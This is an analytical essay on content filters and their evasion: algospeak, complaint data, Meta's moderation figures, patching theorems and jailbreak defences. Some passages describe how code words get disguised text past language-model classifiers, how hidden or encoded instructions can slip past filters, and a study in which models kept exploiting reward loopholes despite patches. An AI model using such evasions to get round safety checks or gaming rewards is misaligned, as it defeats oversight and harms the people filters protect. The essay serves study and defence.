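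These denials may be true and still tell creators little. A classifier contains no word list, but a particular word can raise a video's score enough for the software to hide it. The suspicion also has some basis. The linguist Kendra Calhoun points out in University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) that years of research have shown several platforms suppressing the language of marginalised people. But the creators interviewed in 2022 disagreed about how far to go in disguising what they said. One, who talked openly about abortion rights, was surprised that others felt they had to disguise the subject, and doubted that anyone was checking.

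Self-censorship of this kind can outlast its cause. A creator who always writes "unalive" never finds out what would happen to a video that said "kill", so she has no reason to change her mind. Her viewers see the substitute and conclude that the plain word must be risky to use. Even if TikTok announced that it had removed every rule about the word, many creators would probably not believe it.

Some people now use these words without thinking about filters. In *Dodging the algorithm*, a 2026 column in DePaul University's student newspaper, The DePaulia, a student writes that "unalive" has moved from comment sections into everyday conversation, and admits to using algospeak without noticing. The student also reports that political pressure has made many users more cautious since American investors took control of TikTok in January 2026. This is one student's impression, and there seem to be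 no counts of how often people use such words in speech or how often they mean to evade anything.

Still, "unalive" has lasted. One of the creators predicted in 2022 that TikTok would soon suppress it. Four years later, people still use it with the same meaning. So while some spellings come and go as the software is updated to detect them, a few words become part of the language.

### How well do language models recognise the codes?

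Fillies and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test. GPT-4o-mini caught unfamiliar spellings but missed code words, and the results were much the same for the other six models they tried, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and a small version of Meta's Llama. For each sentence, the researchers had a model pick out the words that had most influenced its judgement that the sentence was misinformation. They then disguised those words one by one, starting with the most influential.

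Replacing about two or three words with code words got half the sentences past any of the seven models. Altered spellings, such as digits in place of letters, worked less well. After five such changes, six of the models still caught more than half the sentences, because a convention like writing 3 for e appears very often in their training data.

Newer and larger models were no better with code words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast missed half the sentences after about 1.7 substitutions, compared with 2.7 for the small Llama model. These misses don't necessarily show a lack of intelligence. If a sentence about masks names an unrelated object instead, it may make no false medical claim to a reader who doesn't know the code, and a model that takes it literally has answered correctly.

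All twenty original sentences were misinformation, so the test didn't measure how often a model would flag a harmless sentence disguised the same way. A model that flagged anything written strangely would have scored very well. Fillies and colleagues noticed signs of this with emojis, where models could flag a sentence as odd even when they couldn't identify what the emojis stood for. On TikTok, such a model would presumably also flag the people who misspelled "recovery".

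It also tested the hardest case for a filter, in which the code is new and the model sees only one sentence. An operator can look at the replies, the account's other posts and how thousands of people use the same word. Codes that reach a mass audience also end up in newspaper articles and academic lists, so later models can learn them from their training text. A current model would have little trouble understanding "unalive".

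### Escalation, departure or a tolerated euphemism

If software can recognise "unalive" and people still use it, TikTok either relies on something cruder or has chosen to allow the word. The second seems likely in at least some cases, though no company has said so. Most people who write "unalive" are not threatening anyone, and advertisers may mind a feed full of euphemisms less than one full of explicit talk of killing. In those cases, the cycle stops because the operator has stopped patching, but someone who wants to encourage suicide can still use the word to evade the filter.

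Instagram could not settle for a euphemism in this way, because it objected to the pictures and not just the word above them, so a new tag that led to the same pictures was as bad as the old one. Strangers had to be able to guess the variants, which kept most of them close enough to the original for a researcher's search patterns to find. Instagram could have used similar patterns, but somebody had to check the matches by hand, and a pattern loose enough to catch every variant of "ana" would also catch many people's names. The posts end in November 2014, too early to show whether the variation eventually levelled off.

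Of the three responses, abandoning tags is the easiest to mistake for success. If members rely on profiles, followers and recommendations instead, an operator who counts tagged posts will think the problem is shrinking. It may really have shrunk somewhat, because newcomers find it harder to get in. All three responses can occur in one community at the same time, with new members respelling tags, established members no longer using them, and everyone sharing a euphemism that the platform tolerates.

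In each case the blocked word becomes rarer, as it would if people had given up, so an operator can't tell by counting the word which of these has happened. The operator can tell by following the same people after the block. Roblox does roughly this when it looks for users whose messages its filter used to catch but no longer does.

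## What do complaints reveal, and what do they miss?

An operator that doesn't follow its users in this way learns of many evasions only through complaints. These are a rather selective measure, because an evasion leads to a complaint only if the forbidden content reaches someone who recognises it, objects to it and takes the trouble to report it.

Content that circulates among willing users, like the eating-disorder posts on Instagram, never meets the first condition. People who profit from a gap in the filter also keep quiet about it. Spammers want new wording that works to keep working, and people who find a jailbreak may want the same, which is one reason AI companies offer money for jailbreak reports. Scams go unreported for as long as they succeed, because the victims don't recognise them as scams.

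### Why a fall in complaints is hard to interpret

Suppose that 1,000 messages evade a filter in a month, that half of them each reach one person who objects, and that a fifth of those people report what they saw. The operator receives 100 reports. If it receives only 50 the next month, the number of evasions could have halved, the evaders could have become better at keeping their messages among themselves, so that only a quarter reached an objector, or the objectors could have grown tired of reporting, so that only a tenth of them still did.

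Offenders can also move. Meta (2026) reports that enforcement against scam compounds in Southeast Asia coincided with signs that the operations were surfacing in other countries, and concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Anyone who counted complaints only in the original countries would have seen an improvement.

People who leave a platform also stop complaining to it. In a survey for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025), 28 respondents had stopped using the platforms where they suffered abuse, and those with the most serious experiences were much more likely to have left. A platform may therefore lose complaints from the people with the most to report.

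An operator can distinguish some of these cases by having reviewers judge a random sample of what people see, whether or not anyone has complained. Meta does this and publishes the result as *prevalence*, the estimated share of all views that went to content breaking its rules. The method needs very large samples for rare offences, since a violation that accounts for one view in 10,000 will turn up about once in every 10,000 views sampled. It also misses any coded language that the reviewers don't understand.

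### Who reports, and what

Most people who come across harmful content do not report it. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) cites 2023 Ofcom research in which only 20% of British internet users had reported the last harmful thing they saw. In Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), 12% of children aged 11 to 17 who had recently seen harmful content reported it, although 87% of the age group knew that reporting tools existed. Almost half of those who had seen such content ignored it or scrolled past it. Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025) gives a higher figure, 36%, probably because it counts children who had ever reported harm to a platform and not just those who reported one particular item.

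The reason children most often gave Ofcom for not reporting was that they didn't know how. Others have seen reports fail. Only 27% of the children who had reported something said the service took it down, and a fourteen-year-old whose friend had reported a TikTok video without result concluded that "there's no point reporting stuff".

Fear deters others from reporting. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) examines how well people with impaired sight can use the reporting tools on Facebook and X. One participant had heard rumours that platforms penalise users for suspicious behaviour and was afraid of making a mistake on the form. One of the abuse victims in the earlier survey also worried about being banned for reporting incorrectly.

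People also report selectively. Enock and her co-authors ran five experiments in which Americans read invented comments under a news story and flagged any that they would normally report. Half the comments were abusive and half were merely critical. Participants flagged roughly 50 to 60% of the abuse and less than 5% of the criticism, so they could tell the two apart. But they flagged abuse of their own side more often than abuse of the other, with odds between 17% and 63% higher. The gap is smaller in plain percentages. In the experiment where it was widest, participants flagged 65.4% of the abuse against their own side and 53.7% of the rest. Where it was narrowest, they flagged 60.4% and 56.6%.

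These participants were paid and had just read instructions to flag things, so the surveys are a better guide to how often people report in ordinary life, but the bias probably carries over. If so, a platform where one side is much larger will get more complaints about abuse of that side, and patching in response to those complaints will make its filter better at protecting the majority.

### How much of what platforms remove starts with a report?

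According to the platforms, complaints reveal very little. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.1% of them before any user reported them, so fewer than 1.6 million removals followed a report. Software removed 152.6 million of the videos, or 87%, which means TikTok removed at least 21 million by other means, presumably human review, before anyone reported them. ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* gives 99.3% as the share found before a report in the first quarter of 2026.

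The European Commission gives a similar figure for online platforms in general, saying that they make more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative. The US House Judiciary Committee Democrats quote its statement in a paper on EU law. Meta's share is lower for some offences. It removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

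These percentages don't count the forbidden posts that platforms failed to remove. A site with a million forbidden posts might remove 99,000 with software and another 1,000 after user reports, leaving 900,000 up. It could truthfully announce that its software found 99% of the removed posts before anyone reported them, even though 90% of the forbidden posts are still up. The 99% figure would rise if users stopped reporting posts.

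Complaints can matter a great deal even if they account for only 1% of removals. If a user reports a new spelling and the operator adds it to the filter, the report accounts for one removal, while the thousands of posts that the filter then catches count as found by software. The share also gives the first report of an evasion the same weight as the thousandth, though the first is far more useful to the operator.

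Moderation software does worst when the offence depends on who is speaking to whom. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that bullying is highly personal and harder to detect automatically, so the company also relies on user reports. But its prevalence figure for bullying includes only cases that a reviewer can judge without knowing the context. The sample used to estimate prevalence might show what user reports miss, but it leaves out many of the cases where Meta needs those reports most.

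### What happened when Meta relied more on reports

In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would rely more on someone reporting the content before it acted. Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director known for his work on harassment, was more worried about this change than about the end of the company's fact-checking programme, which was getting most of the attention.

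Meta switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes and raised the thresholds of others because of over-blocking. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals were mistakes.

This looks like a messy natural experiment on what complaints can do by themselves. Meta loosened some of its rules and began recommending more political content at the same time, and there is no comparable, unchanged platform to measure against.

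After Meta reduced content moderation, user reports did not make up for the drop in automatic removals. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives figures from Meta's transparency reports, compiled by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit. Automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while the figure for user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. If the user-report figure counts removals that followed a report, as seems likely, reports made up for about half a million of the nearly 18 million lost automatic removals.

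Some of those 18 million removals would have been mistakes. If two in ten of the original 35 million were mistaken, the change could have prevented at most 7 million mistaken removals, which still leaves more than 10 million fewer correct ones. The looser rules would have allowed some of these posts, but it is hard to believe that they would have allowed all of them.

Meta did make fewer mistakes. It estimated that errors in the United States halved within the first quarter, and by August its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. However, a company that removes half as much content with no more care than before will also halve its mistakes, as Social Media Today roughly pointed out. A better measure is *precision*, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90%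 on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, and by mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%. This improves on the 80 to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, but by less than "75% fewer mistakes" suggests.

Meta also reported that prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook, for which Meta's successive reports gave a different explanation nearly every time:

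| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher, no figure in the summary | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
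| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500. Each explanation may be correct, and the third means that the figures before and after mid-2025 aren't strictly comparable. But Meta itself blamed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 on its attempt to make fewer mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to bring the level back down.

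The CCDH found a much larger change in a narrower group. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the new policy (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). According to Ynet, violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments from 6,900 to over 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Threats rose from about 0.08% to 0.14% of comments and hate from 0.31% to 0.54%, while bullying stayed at 0.71%. The politicians received about three times as much abuse, which is what matters to them, but most of the increase came from the growth in comments. Weaker filtering can explain at most the rest, because the looser rules may also have encouraged people to write things they would previously have kept to themselves.

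Meta replied that its own data showed a stable prevalence of hate speech throughout 2025. This could also be true, since comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. But Meta had also changed its hate speech rules, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the reported stability is misleading because the change affected how Meta assesses violations. Prevalence no longer includes posts that the new rules allow, even if they upset many people.

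### Complaints about blocking too much

People also complain when a filter blocks something harmless, and this usually happens to many more people than the filter's accuracy would suggest. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are forbidden, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,000 will stop 950 forbidden messages, miss 50, and block 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than one in eleven of the 10,940 blocked messages is forbidden.

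The filter isn't especially bad, but harmless messages are so much more common than forbidden ones that even a small error rate on them produces more errors than there are forbidden messages to find. Meta reports that nine in ten of its removals are correct. To match that, this filter could wrongly block only about 106 messages, or one harmless message in 9,500.

Now suppose that each missed forbidden message and each wrongly blocked harmless one affects one person, and that one in ten of those people complains. The operator receives 5 complaints about missed messages and 999 about wrongful blocks. If it responds to whichever group complains more, it will loosen the filter until the two numbers are equal. The new setting might catch 60% of the forbidden messages and wrongly block 0.04% of the rest. It would then miss 400 messages and wrongly block about 400, producing about 40 complaints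 of each kind. Complaints have fallen from 1,004 to 80, and the operator is no longer under pressure to change the filter.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a forbidden message than to block a harmless one. If the forbidden messages are threats, and missing one does as much harm as blocking a hundred harmless messages, the strict filter did 14,990 units of harm (50 × 100 + 9,990) and the loose one does 40,400. Loosening the filter removed 92% of the complaints but nearly tripled the harm. If the forbidden messages are mild swearing, and missing one is only as bad as ten wrongful blocks, the loose filter is much better, with 4,400 units against 10,490. The operator gets the same number of complaints in both cases, so it can't tell from that number which case it is in.

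The balance also shifts if one group complains more readily. A child whose harmless message turns into hash marks will probably just reword it, while a parent who finds a sexual message may write to the company, the regulator and a newspaper. Uneven complaints could therefore leave a children's game with a filter that is too strict, just as they leave an adult social network with one that is too loose. Either filter has reached a steady state of sorts, in which some evasions still work because blocking them would cause more complaints than it prevented.

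Meta says it must balance enforcing too narrowly, which misses violations, against enforcing too broadly, which frustrates people. In 2025 it loosened enforcement considerably, then tightened it slightly when violent content increased. Meta was also under political pressure, and a complaint from a president presumably counts for more than one from a user.

A more accurate filter can reduce both errors at once. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement against nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. The prevalence of that content fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. Overall precision on Facebook remained at about 91%, so the drop doesn't seem to have come from blocking much more harmless content, although Meta gives no separate precision figure for nudity.

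### When the complaint is the attack

People can also use complaints to silence someone. A group that dislikes a writer can report many of their harmless posts, hoping that the operator or its software will treat the number of reports as evidence of a violation. If it does, the writer loses posts or an account without having broken any rule. If the operator then adds the reported wording to its filter, the filter will also block other people's posts that use it.

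The number of reports is a poor guide to how abusive a comment is, even when every report is honest. In one of the experiments by Enock and her co-authors, participants flagged 60.4% of abusive comments about their own side and 4.5% of merely critical ones. At those rates, a critical comment read by 10,000 people on the side it criticizes would collect 450 reports, while an abusive comment about that side read by only 500 of them would collect about 300. An operator that dealt with the most-reported comments first would start with the critical one.

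The operator can have staff read the content before acting, though this is slow and expensive. It can also give less weight to people whose earlier reports were wrong, but it may then discount a newcomer who is the only witness to a new evasion. Penalties for false reports would deter some malicious users, but they would also confirm the fears of people who already hesitate to report abuse because they might get into trouble.

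Automation raises the stakes, since hostile input can corrupt a filter that retrains itself on reported attacks, as *Rapid Poison* showed in 2026.

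## Under what conditions must patching run out of holes to close?

Patching must eventually close every hole if the number of possible evasions is finite, every open hole keeps some chance of discovery, every repair works and no repair comes undone. Majumdar and Chavan proved this in October 2026 and had a computer check the main proofs step by step, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics. But a real filter may not meet these conditions. An operator that relies on complaints fails the discovery condition, because nobody reports an evasion that everyone involved is happy with.

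### The coverage theorem

The model divides time into rounds, which might be days or software updates. In each round the current defence covers part of the attack surface, and the rest is open holes. Testers, users or attackers may find some of the holes, and the operator changes the defence before the next round. A covered attack may still work occasionally, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The operator may therefore count an attack as covered once it succeeds less often than a chosen threshold.

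The theorem has three conditions besides a finite surface. *Persistent discovery* means that in every round, the operator has a probability of at least ε of learning of each open hole. Testers may prefer some kinds of hole and change their methods as they learn, as long as no open hole's chance of discovery falls below ε. *Effective repair* means that the operator closes every hole it learns of by the next round. Retention, as before, means that closed holes stay closed.

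If N holes are open at the start and T is the first round with none left, then

P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

Any single hole survives a round with probability at most 1 − ε, because discovering a hole leads to its permanent repair. It survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The probability that at least one of the N holes survives can't exceed the sum of their individual survival probabilities, which gives the formula. Its right-hand side shrinks to zero as t grows.

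The formula also shows that ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to close every hole with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 holes, a 1% chance of discovery per round and a 5% risk of leaving a hole open, that is 991 rounds. The average number of open holes falls to about ten after 459 rounds, so more than half of the rounds are needed to make sure the last ten are closed.

With a million holes, the waiting time rises only to 1,682 rounds because N appears inside a logarithm. But this assumes ε stays at 1%, so testers find 10,000 holes in the first round instead of ten. If the operator learns of only one hole per round, a larger surface makes each hole harder to find, and the waiting time grows at least in proportion to the number of holes.

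These conditions don't require the filter to let harmless messages through, so an operator that blocks every message satisfies them all in one round. To address this, Majumdar and Chavan separately propose that the operator keep two growing lists, one of known attacks that every update must block and one of harmless messages that every update must let through. The attack list also tests retention, but only for the attacks on it.

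### What a general patch is worth

Suppose that each round turns up one of 1,000 equally likely holes at random, possibly one the operator has already closed. If each patch closes only the hole just found, closing all 1,000 takes about 7,485 rounds on average. The first 500 take only about 693 rounds, since most discoveries are still new. The last hole alone takes 1,000 rounds on average, because each round has one chance in 1,000 of finding it.

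If the holes fall into twenty families of fifty, and finding any member lets the operator close the whole family, the average number of rounds needed to close them all drops to about 72. That is about a hundred times faster, even though each patch closes only fifty times as many holes.

Some evasions come in families like this, such as the variants of #thighgap on Instagram. If each patch has only an even chance of closing its family, the average doubles to about 144 rounds, provided that failed patches don't undo earlier ones. Uneven family sizes raise the average more. If one of the twenty families contains a single hole, finding that hole takes 1,000 rounds on average, however quickly the operator closes the other nineteen.

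The operator also has to infer a general patch from a few examples. A classic method starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and blocks whatever most of them would block. After each mistake, the operator discards every candidate that was wrong, which is at least half of them. With 1,000 candidates, the method makes at most nine mistakes before only the perfect rule is left.

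This can fail completely when users adapt. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) studies people who see the current rule and change what they present in order to pass, like loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their scores. The operator sees only the altered version, and the same person would have altered something else under a different rule. A mistake may therefore reveal very little about which candidate rules are wrong, and the classic method can keep making mistakes forever.

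Ahmadi and colleagues redesigned the method so that the mistakes stop. The maximum number of mistakes is proportional to Δ times the logarithm of the number of candidates, where Δ is the largest number of alternatives that any user can switch to. They also prove that no method without randomness can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes. So a filter can converge against people who game it, but the guarantee weakens as their options increase. It also holds only if the operator knows those options in advance and has a perfect rule among the candidates.

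If the operator doesn't know what options evaders have, it can try the candidate filters one at a time and drop each after its first mistake. With 1,000 candidates, it could make 999 mistakes. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) cites a proof that in one version of the problem no method can guarantee substantially fewer mistakes.

### Finite and growing surfaces

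Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes its own attack surface is finite. In 2026 its developers searched the browser's code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws. They then tried an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more. "The defects are finite," they wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*, "and we are entering a world where we can finally find them all."

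They may be right, but the 22 flaws found in the first search were a poor guide to how many remained. A better tester raises ε for holes that a weaker one would hardly ever find. Mozilla adds in a footnote that AI-written code could become so complex that new bugs appear as fast as the tools find old ones. Mozilla can decide what code goes into Firefox, but the operator of a chat filter has no such control over slang.

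Majumdar and Chavan model a growing attack surface by letting the maximum length of an interaction increase. Longer conversations allow attacks that wouldn't have fit before. If each attack keeps some chance of being discovered after it becomes possible, and repairs work and last, the operator eventually closes each one for good. There is also a day by which every attack of up to 100 words has stopped working, and a later day for 200 words. But if the limit keeps rising, there may be no day on which every attack then possible has stopped working. A patient attacker needs only one working attack, so Majumdar and Chavan next consider what would make attackers stop looking.

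Even a fixed limit on prompt length may help little in practice. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, points out that current language models accept prompts as long as a shelf of books, and that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every string of that length.

The chance of discovering a hole may fall over time, for example because the operator tests its older defences less often. The operator is still certain to find the hole eventually if the chances for each round add up to infinity. For example, if the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the probability that the hole survives n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero. But if the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the hole has an even chance of staying open forever.

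### What happens when a condition fails

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. Each row starts with 1,000 open holes, and in each round the operator has a 0.10 probability of closing each open hole it can discover.

| Average number of open holes | After 10 rounds | After 20 | After 40 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 349 | 122 | 15 | 0.03 |
| Nobody ever reports 20 of the holes | 362 | 139 | 34 | 20 |
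| Closed holes reopen with probability 0.01 | 374 | 179 | 100 | 91 |
| Five new holes appear each round | 381 | 165 | 64 | 50 |

After ten rounds, all four operators have closed more than 60% of their holes and may believe they will eventually close them all. An operator that doesn't know the underlying rates would have trouble telling which row describes it. Progress would look even better to the operator in the second row, because its list of known holes does reach zero.

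If closed holes can reopen, about 9% of the holes are open in the long run. At that level, 10% of the 91 open holes close each round and 1% of the 909 closed holes reopen, so about nine close and about nine reopen.

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured how often updates reopen holes in classifiers that detect malicious phone apps. Security companies receive too many new samples to retrain on all the old ones each time, so they update the classifier mainly on recent data. After such updates, the classifier missed up to 3–6% of the malicious apps it had previously caught. This could happen even when overall accuracy improved, because an update can introduce new errors while fixing a larger number of old ones.

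If the filter in the table reopened 3% of its closed holes per round instead of 1%, about 23% would stay open. Ghiani and colleagues reduced the problem by up to half with a training penalty for changing the output on examples the old version classified correctly. Halving the 3% rate would lower the share of open holes to about 13%.

Language models can regress in the same way. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one release markedly improved robustness to attack, but the next minor update reversed most of that improvement.

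The operator in the last row reaches a steady state with fifty open holes. General patches can lower that number by closing whole families of evasions. If four of every five new evasions belong to families the operator has already closed, the number falls to ten.

A simulation in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives some idea of how new loopholes can keep appearing despite patching. Language models learned to exploit loopholes in simulated rules, on subjects such as drug patents and credit cards, while the researchers kept patching the rules. In five such environments, the models were still finding loopholes after 100 rounds. Later exploits often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but complied more closely with the wording of the patches. The researchers conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward the models are pursuing. Because their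 count is cumulative, it shows that the models kept finding loopholes but doesn't show that the number of open loopholes grew.

An operator can estimate from its own records how much remains undiscovered. By a long-standing statistical rule, the chance that the next report will describe a new evasion is roughly the number of evasions seen exactly once divided by the total number of reports. If 25 of 500 reports describe an evasion that nobody else has reported, that chance is roughly 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound of this kind that remains valid if the operator checks the results as they come in and decides when to stop. The bound assumes that failures are independent samples from a distribution that doesn't change. That is reasonable for accidental failures but not for deliberate evasion, because people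 change what they send after an evasion is blocked.

### Proofs that no filter is perfect

Several papers prove that certain kinds of filter cannot be perfect, which might seem to contradict the coverage theorem. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. He considers statements of the form "every program that produces this prompt is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

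Suppose an automatic checker could verify a proof that no program shorter than n bits can produce a particular prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and output the first prompt for which the checker accepted such a proof. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n this program is shorter than n bits. It would then output a prompt that no program that short can produce, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify such a proof for any prompt once n is large.

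Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't seem to follow from this. The proof shows that the checker can't verify how complicated a prompt is, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. The search in the proof also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which presupposes some way of recognising them. Vassilev shows that there are infinitely many adversarial prompts by adding harmless text to one that already works, but a single patch that ignored the added text might block them all.

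Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite string and ask when a filter can block every forbidden output without blocking any permitted one. Such a filter exists exactly when the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether an output is forbidden. A policy against a list of phrases is decidable. So is any policy for outputs of limited length, although nobody may know how to build the filter.

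A policy about what programs do is usually undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes and was unsettled when the paper appeared. A program could search for a counterexample and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a filter that judged every program correctly from its code would also have to settle the conjecture, along with many other open problems.

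In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply this kind of result to language models, which can write programs. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and real outputs have limited length, so they add an argument for outputs of limited length. A user might ask a model to encode its answer so that only the user can decode it. If an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden, and any string could be the encoding of one, then a filter that sees only the output has to block everything or nothing.

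This assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user asks for and that the filter doesn't know which one the user has in mind. It also uses a very strict standard, under which a weather report counts as forbidden because some code would turn it into instructions for a crime. A filter that also reads the request may see that the user asked for an encoding, and Glukhov and colleagues don't claim that their second argument covers filters on requests. The escape they describe is to allow only pre-approved outputs, which works but makes the model much less useful. (It is roughly what Disney did with SpeedChat.)

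Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, but those outputs may hardly ever occur. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks harmless outputs as rarely as you like, for example less than once in a million times. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that hard cases are atypical and come from adversaries. This finding is less reassuring for an operator whose users are looking for hard cases.

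### What changes when the filter can change

An operator that can revise its verdicts can eventually reach the right verdict on each program, although no single algorithm can give all the right verdicts at the start. The operator numbers all possible programs and, on day t, runs the first t of them for t steps in a sealed test environment. It blocks any that perform a forbidden action and allows the rest. Every harmful program is eventually blocked and stays blocked, while no harmless program is ever blocked, so the verdict on each program changes at most once.

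This is purely reactive patching, and it never proves that an allowed program is safe. The operator will eventually block the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture if a counterexample exists. If none exists, the program stays allowed forever, and the operator never learns from the tests that it was harmless.

The method also depends on violations being observable. Pérez-Acle compares a rule against a forbidden action with a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. Watching for long enough will reveal any breach of the first rule, but no amount of watching can confirm a breach of the second, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

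*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blocklist catches every program in a dangerous class, because such classes are infinite. This is true of each version of a blocklist, but a program that one version misses may be added to the next, just as the numbered spellings stopped working one by one. Majumdar and Chavan make a similar reply to Vassilev. They accept that every fixed defence misses something, but point out that what is missed may change from one defence to the next. Vassilev also recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy, since prompts that beat the old version may fail against the new one.

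Majumdar and Chavan also prove a limit to the reply. If patching ever reaches full coverage of a finite surface, the filter in force then is a fixed filter with no holes. So if every filter of a certain kind has a hole somewhere on that surface, switching between filters of that kind will never close them all.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. A harmful instruction hidden in such a puzzle reaches a model that has time to open it, while a faster filter can't even tell that the prompt contains an instruction.

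They also prove that for any model, there is another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Harm here depends on a standard that neither the model nor the filter can consult, a bit like a business plan whose damage becomes clear only when someone carries it out.

Both results show that troublesome models can exist, not that current ones behave this way. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical.

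Against a model like theirs, an operator could still add each harmful prompt to a blocklist after discovering it, but there would be far too many to block one at a time. The operator couldn't write a single patch for the whole family, because a fast filter can't compute anything that separates these prompts from ordinary ones. To do better, the operator would have to retrain the model to stop following hidden instructions, or give the filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a filter that powerful would need checking too, and that an operator who trusted it might as well use it in place of the model.

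## Does repeated attack and repair harden a system when it is measured?

Patching goes much faster if one patch closes a family of holes, but we can't tell from the mathematics how often real patches do that. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured this for jailbreaks, using models that are now old.

### What a filter can learn from one example

Their test, RapidResponseBench, covers six jailbreak strategies. Some encode the forbidden request, for example, and others work up to it over a conversation. The researchers put three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, behind another model that screened incoming requests. They then showed the defence one successful jailbreak per strategy and had another language model write 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at many different forbidden requests.

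They compared five ways of using the imitations. The best was to retrain the screening model on them, together with harmless requests. This cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new jailbreaks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on unseen variants of those strategies. Another defence used the imitations to write pattern-matching rules, which are closer to a blocklist. The rules cut attack success more than fifteenfold on the original strategies, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than retraining did.

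All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests. Retraining added very few refusals, but the test slightly understates the increase. The harmless requests used in training came from the same collection as those in the test, so the screening model had learned what to expect.

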